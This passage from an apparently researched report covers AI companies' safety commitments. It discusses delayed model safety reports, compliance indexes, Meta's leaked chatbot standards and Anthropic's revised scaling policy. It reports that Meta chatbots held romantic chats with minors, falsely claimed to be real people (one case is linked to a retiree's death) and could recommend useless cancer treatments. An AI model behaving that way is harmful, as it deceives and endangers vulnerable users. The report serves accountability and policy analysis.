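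The Seoul signatories did accept one deadline. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve companies with such a policy that December, including only ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were therefore ten months late by METR's count.

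### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. The company said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the model fell short of the frontier. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) considered the model almost certainly within the scope of the White House promise. The newsletter Transformer noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

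On 2 April Google told the two reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said that in such releases Google makes a model available in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it, and publishes a model card only at the full launch. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

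The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google was already calling the model a "preview". Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight, and the section on safety was brief. Google wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), a longer report apparently followed in late June.

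How much Google published therefore depended on what it called the model. An experimental model got no document, a preview got a short card, and a generally available model would get a technical report. Gülen (2025) wrote in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that exempting experimental models set Google apart from its rivals. Neither promise uses any of these labels. The White House text refers to "public releases", which surely include a model that anyone can use for free.

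Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google has a case if the promise is read literally, because it did publish a report and had never said when it would. The timing was left to the company, as with the promise of "a suitable period" of outside testing in the earlier example. But a safety report is meant to help people decide whether and how to use a model, and for 34 days they could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without seeing the detailed results.

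Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the sparse model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them but had a policy of withholding the results until the full launch. The first would be much worse, since the Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment. Google's statement that it tested the model beforehand supports the second, but outsiders had no other evidence of the tests. Dated test records would show which explanation is correct.

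Bankston also saw a problem in Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Developers often fine-tune a model for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave very differently from the original. If the report came out before the fine-tuned version existed, nobody outside Google would learn how that version performed.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's explanation fits the promises better than Google's, since the July 2023 wording covers only models that advance the frontier. OpenAI also seems to have applied the distinction consistently that week, because it published a report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them on 16 April.

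The distinction is flawed because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the existence of a better model does not make it safer. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would withhold a model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

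In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It said it had tested the tool rigorously, but it published the safety report 22 days after the release, the same delay as for Google's first card.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. xAI's model card for Grok 4 has the date 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it later than the date suggests. The card covers refusals of harmful requests, tendencies such as deception, and knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Even on the earlier date, people had been using the model for six weeks.

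| Model | Public access | First safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 22 days later | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card at release, and none planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 42 days later | None in TIME's report |

Critics blamed competition. Bankston spoke of a "race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. Both were inferring this from outside the companies. Google's wish to reach more people "asap" shows that it was in a hurry, but not that a rival was the reason. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI documented o3 on time in the same month. Google also had a model card ready when it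 released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, as Willison noted that day. The rivalry had hardly eased by then, so a company could evidently publish on time if it made doing so a priority.

### The complaint from British parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the group's website now lists 63. They sit in the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group was also concerned about other companies but had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

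The signatories accused Google of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

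Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had checked Gemini 2.5. It named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had not answered journalists' questions about this in April, so outsiders learned of it five months late, and only after parliamentarians had complained.

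The complaint about paragraph VIII is strong, because Google's document of 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any, which barely explains how outsiders were involved. The complaint about testing before release is weaker, because Google had made no definite promise to let the British institute test the model first. The companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the Seoul text defines a company's home government by the location of its headquarters, which for Google means the United States. The signatories also wrote that only a minimal model card was available a month after the release, overlooking the 17 pages Google added on 28 April.

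They had little to appeal to except the promise. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the technology minister, had said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align itself with the Trump administration.

### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

Wang and colleagues checked more systematically whether companies had kept their White House promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed it had done what the excerpt described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team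 discussed the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The researchers considered only evidence from before 2025, so Google's score does not reflect its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a few months later without a report.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section gives it as 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. This commitment has three indicators, and three companies met two of them while none met all three. Even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would be only 21%.

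Companies also averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand the technology. Every company, however, reported what its models can do. The researchers note that the market rewards this kind of reporting because it is also advertising.

A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish. The others committed companies to actions, such as guarding their model weights, that they may take without describing them. Some may keep quiet for security reasons, and others may lack permission to reveal what they have told a government.

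The scores can also be too generous. Most companies got the full score for watermarking (marking audio and images as AI-generated), but half of the sixteen make no models that generate audio or images. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

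These objections are much weaker for the sixth commitment, because failing to publish a promised safety report is itself a breach. But the indicators for that commitment cover what a company reported, not when, so a company could score full marks with a report published months after the model's release.

### Two indexes of transparency and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic ranking, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built their models, what the models can do, what risks they pose, and how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, partly because the index added indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, so a company's rank depends heavily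 on which disclosures are counted.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using expert judgement instead of a checklist. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

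| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- |

The top three companies all scored higher on information sharing than overall, which suggests that the experts thought more highly of their openness than of their safety. No company got above a D+ in existential safety, the lowest-graded area, which covers plans for controlling far more powerful systems.

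One reason to be careful with this index is that the experts could weight the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody can check how a C+ came about. The institute also supplemented public documents with a questionnaire, and the five companies that returned it took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have given the experts more to reward. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with it. One is whether a company replied to the questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

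A company can also raise any score based largely on disclosure by writing more, without testing any better. Such a score may even discourage candour, because a company that publishes an alarming test result gives its critics something to quote that they would not have had if it had never run the test. Still, the alternative is to take companies at their word. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

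### Were the 2026 releases on time?

The evidence for 2026 is incomplete, partly because none of the Future of Life Institute's indicators measures how long a report took to appear. Anthropic was on time with at least one important model, Claude Fable 5. It released the model to the public on 9 June 2026 and published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* the same day. But Anthropic already had the best grade for information sharing, so this is weak evidence about xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. A fair assessment would need the release date and report date of every major model, including those that a company calls a preview or says are not at the frontier. Since January 2026 California has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's could now have legal consequences.

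## Meta's internal rules for chatbots that talk to children

Meta's rules for its chatbots were harder to criticise than Google's late safety report, because Google's promises were public, while Meta kept its rules internal until journalists obtained a copy. The public first learned of the rules on 14 August 2025, from Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

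The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It set out which answers the employees and contractors who build and train these products should treat as acceptable. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the document listed legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, as its approvers.

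### What the standards allowed and forbade

The standards allowed a chatbot to have a "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child. Sample answers marked as acceptable included romantic role-play with a minor and admiring remarks about an eight-year-old's body. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta officially limits its chatbots to people aged 13 and over, yet its standards included rules for conversations with younger children. Senator Ed Markey pointed out this contradiction in a letter to Meta. He had first urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots in September 2023.

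On other subjects, the standards barred chatbots from encouraging crime or giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice. But an exception to the ban on hate speech let them argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, and they could make up a story about a living person's health if they added that it was untrue.

### How an example becomes a rule

A public policy is usually short and general, but contractors have to judge particular answers, and their judgements can serve as a reward signal in training. Suppose a public policy forbids sexualised role-play with minors but doesn't say whether a chatbot may play a minor's boyfriend. If a 14-year-old asks the chatbot to be her boyfriend, one contractor might accept an affectionate yes and another might reject it. If the internal guide marks a similar answer as acceptable, both will accept it, and the model will learn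 to answer other teenagers the same way.

Meta's standards handled violent images similarly. If a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic picture of one girl impaling another. Few people could have predicted that line from a general rule against violent content.

Meta also treated the absence of a rule as permission. In one example, a chatbot could recommend a useless crystal treatment for advanced colon cancer because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The standards also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose mind had declined after a stroke, fell and died in March 2025 while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot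 had told him that it was real and given him an address. Meta declined to comment on his death.

According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They only had to meet a minimum standard, which matters when training pushes a chatbot towards that minimum. As OpenAI found with GPT-4o, training on users' approval rewards whatever users enjoy. If flirtation keeps a teenager talking and the raters have no grounds to reject it, a chatbot trained this way will tend to flirt.

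Willison understood why Meta had kept the document confidential, but found this frustrating because such documents are among the best guides to how these systems will behave. The risk that people would evade the rules could justify hiding the exact wording of some of them, but not the fact that they generally allowed romantic conversations with children, which a parent would have wanted to know.

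### Meta's public position and its explanation

Meta was presenting itself as a protector of children at the time. Belanger (2025) noted in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* that the company had carried out arguably its biggest purge of child predators from Facebook and Instagram earlier that summer. In April, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. Meta did not deny this but called the newspaper's test "manufactured", according to Fortune (2025). An outsider could reasonably have taken the behaviour for a malfunction until the leaked standards showed that Meta had approved at least the milder part of it.

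Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He said Meta had removed them and such conversations should never have been allowed, and he acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. But a contractor who approved a romantic answer to a child would have been following the company's instructions, so better enforcement of the standards would not have prevented such answers.

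Somebody must have thought about these passages, because they contained a general permission, several sample answers and a separate limit for children under 13. A single stray example in 200 pages could easily have been an error. In Meta's favour, people who approve a long manual may not read every example, so the chief ethicist's approval does not prove that he or she saw these. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them and declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not verify the change.

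### Engagement and impatience with caution

Current and former employees who worked on Meta's chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. These accounts come from unnamed people describing meetings and concern companion chatbots in general, not the standards' passages about children.

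Better evidence emerged on 26 January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed internal Meta emails and messages in a lawsuit over child safety. He had obtained them through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. Meta had resisted handing over some of its chatbot records, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

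Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, quotes several of the messages. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults have romantic chats with characters who were minors was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. In March an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. If that was accurate, romantic conversation with teenagers was a planned feature, which makes it harder to believe that the passages in the standards were a mistake.

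The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited, and some of them help him. In February 2024, one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to keep sexually "explicit" conversations from at least younger teenagers and to stop adults using underage characters for romance. Stone cited this message and accused the state of "cherry-picking". But according to a summary of a meeting that month, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and non-censorship.

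The messages show that safety staff lost the argument over parental controls but apparently won on underage characters. That win may have had little effect, because the Journal still found sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms in April 2025.

There is little evidence that rivals influenced these decisions. Horwitz mentions start-ups racing to popularise virtual companions, and Meta may have feared losing young users to them, but none of the messages quoted in the report mentions a competitor. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations and that a backlash would follow. The "race to the top" argument depends on companies acting on such warnings to protect their reputations, but Meta seems to have acted only after the backlash began.

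### Letters, inquiries and Meta's own changes

The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He gave Meta until 19 September to produce every version of the standards and documents showing who changed them, when and why. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids* quotes their warning: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Twenty-eight attorneys general had already written to Meta in May about sexual conversations with its assistant. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

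The commission's orders required Meta to provide information but not to change its chatbots. Meta made the first changes itself. It announced that from 2026 parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, according to Observatorul Prahovean's *Părinții vor avea control parental asupra chatboților AI utilizați de copii*, a Romanian news report based on Reuters. Safety staff had reportedly asked for something similar in 2024. In January 2026, days before New Mexico's filing became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

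### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico had sued Meta in December 2023, before the companion chatbots came out, and its case was mainly about social media. Because the lawsuit was already under way, the state could use it to obtain the chatbot records, and the trial date was only months after the Reuters report.

A jury heard the first phase between 2 February and 24 March 2026. It found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. The verdict concerned what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms, not the chatbot standards.

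Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase without a jury. On 6 August 2026, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta must also prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and adults from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors.

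Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its age checks and safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected misuse. He also said Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, and he adopted many of its proposals.

In deciding the remedy, Biedscheid refused to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay partly because Meta's competitors use them too, and limits on Meta alone could harm its business. He rejected stricter age checks partly because users would move to platforms outside the case. He also cited constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

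He made no such concession for chatbots and did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a chatbot's answer comes from Meta's own system rather than from another user. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, drew that distinction when Reuters asked her about the standards, but said the legal questions remained unsettled.

The chatbot order applies only in New Mexico and has no implementation deadline, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). It lasts five years, but that period pauses during any appeal if Meta pays a bond. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez thought the appeal could take "months, if not years", according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

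### The settlement with other states

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a federal case in which a large group of states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. Meta denied the allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) put the cost at up to $17 billion over ten years. AP (2026) reported up to $18 billion, probably because it included a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) does in its total of about $18 billion. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* reported that the judge had not yet approved the settlement but had indicated that she was likely to.

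The terms NPR describes include time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor, but nothing specifically about chatbots. Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that Torrez complained the settlement left out protections New Mexico had already won.

Some of the settlement's terms also depend on what competitors do. The default limit for under-18s is two hours a day, falling to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar measures. Meta's payments also rise if other companies join. This works like a competitor clause, except that the states agreed to it and the safeguard becomes stricter when rivals cooperate. It may encourage the states to pursue the other platforms, but until those platforms join, Meta's under-18 users get the weaker two-hour limit.

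### From the first warnings to a court order

Reuters did not report when Meta adopted the standards, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how long they applied before the public found out. The documents include other dates to count from.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's written objections, January 2024 | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | About 19 months |
| Reuters' questions, August 2025 | Meta's removal of the passages | Less than two weeks |
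| Reuters report | Meta's removal of teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 | About five months |
| Reuters report | New Mexico's chatbot order, 6 August 2026 | 51 weeks |

By the time Biedscheid ruled, Meta had already withdrawn the AI characters from teenagers. Questions from reporters had also led Meta to change its written rules sooner than any government did. But Meta made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them without telling anyone. If the order survives the appeal, Meta will not be able to do that in New Mexico for five years.

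## Anthropic's promise to pause and the clauses about competitors

Anthropic publishes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps the old versions on its website, so outsiders can compare its 2023 promises with its current ones. Nobody could do that with Meta's chatbot standards. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards for a more dangerous model were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do.

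### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give someone substantial help with a biological weapon or to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a threshold needed the safeguards of a higher level. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. The October 2024 plans for ASL-3, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in its version history, include filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for attacks that the filters miss, and a rule that several people must authorise access to the model weights.

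Anthropic was to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more hardware) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It intended the tests to leave room for effective computing power to grow another sixfold before a model reached the threshold.

Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

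The 2023 policy made one narrow exception related to competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only after consulting governments. The brief cites the policy's example of a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent.

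### Old and new wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the main promise but widened the exception. Anthropic no longer needed an emergency to lower its safeguards; it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The wording of the main promise in the table's second row comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

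| Version | Pausing | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
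| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay a "highly capable" model until there is a strong argument that it is safe | Applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | As in 3.0 |

Before 2026, a competitor's carelessness could release Anthropic from its promise to pause. Since then, the promise has applied only if Anthropic first establishes certain facts about its competitors.

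### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains two promises to delay that apply only to highly capable models (roughly, those that could double the pace of AI progress).

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
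- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Suppose that in March Anthropic has a highly capable model, expects to need six months to make it safe, and knows that it is more than a year ahead of every rival. Anthropic must wait, but if a rival with weak safeguards announces in June that it will finish a similar model in August, the promise to wait lapses, even though Anthropic's model may be no safer than it was in March. The policy does not specify how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic judges both the lead and the rival's safeguards.

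Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting would set it back least. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers are tempted to cut corners when their lead is small, and Anthropic no longer promises to resist that temptation.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But it dropped its promise that, whatever other companies did, it would delay future, more dangerous models until stronger safeguards were in place.

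Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both promises to delay but changes the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If AI tools doubled the rate of progress but only offset a slowdown that would have halved it, Anthropic would not consider the second test met, because overall progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. As a result, the promises to delay could remain inactive while AI does a large share of the research.

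### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic describes its reason for loosening the promise to pause as a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company's statement to Business Insider also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

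Some safeguards also depend on what other developers do. For its most dangerous category of models, Anthropic recommends security at about SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND defined for resisting state-backed hackers. The security a company needs depends partly on who might steal from it, and Anthropic points out that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

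In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, still took a similar view of unilateral restraint in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted the industry to slow down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

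The argument about a lone pause is sound if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every developer tends to believe it is the more careful one, so the same argument could justify all of them in going ahead. The argument also assumes that a pause would not change how competitors behave. Where each firm does best by copying the other, as was sometimes true in the earlier example, a credible promise to be careful gives the rival a reason to be careful too. Anthropic gave up some of its influence over rivals when it made its own caution conditional.

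### What the critics object to

The strongest objection is that a promise does not constrain a company that will drop it when it becomes hard to keep. If Anthropic would have kept its promise only while that was easy, it would have behaved much the same without it.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and so made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He credits the company with announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and its business. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can revise it at any time. He also cites another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who says that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely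 failed if the company does not follow the rules it recommends to the whole industry, at least while it is ahead.

### What Anthropic did before the change

The old promise did influence Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It could have used that uncertainty to justify releasing the model without them.

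The same month, however, Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic said it made the change because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and because few employees were capable of stealing the weights. It may have been right, but it lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. It did record the change and the reason, so this was not a silent revision (a material change that a company's own account does not identify).

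Something similar happened in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It admitted this along with several other shortfalls, such as leaving out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the limit to six months, because the shorter one had led staff to rush. The policy seems to have made the company honest about small failures, but it did not stop the company from changing a rule it found inconvenient.

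The timing of version 3.0 partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it was guarding against a model with goals of its own. But it had already published such a report on Opus 4.6, so the old rules would probably not have forced a pause that month, though they might have if a model had crossed the next threshold.

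Anthropic's version history records no pause under the old policy, and version 3.0 states that the dilemma of whether to pause while others continued had "not yet arisen". The promise led Anthropic to build safeguards and publish reports, but there is no good evidence that it ever prevented a launch. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if doing so had meant giving up a launch.

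### What it has done since

Anthropic continued to take precautions after the change. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one roadmap goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers. But a revision in July loosened the rule on sharing the full reports within the company, which Anthropic now has to show to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance.

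Even Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), grants that the company sometimes does things he appreciates "at substantial cost". Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Since April, its policy has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause when no rule requires it to.

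So far Anthropic's conduct fits its own account better than the prediction that it would do little to interfere with business. But customers, governments and rivals cannot plan around a pause that Anthropic is not obliged to make. The company may be moving back towards a rule. In October it announced that it would produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

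### Marginal risk

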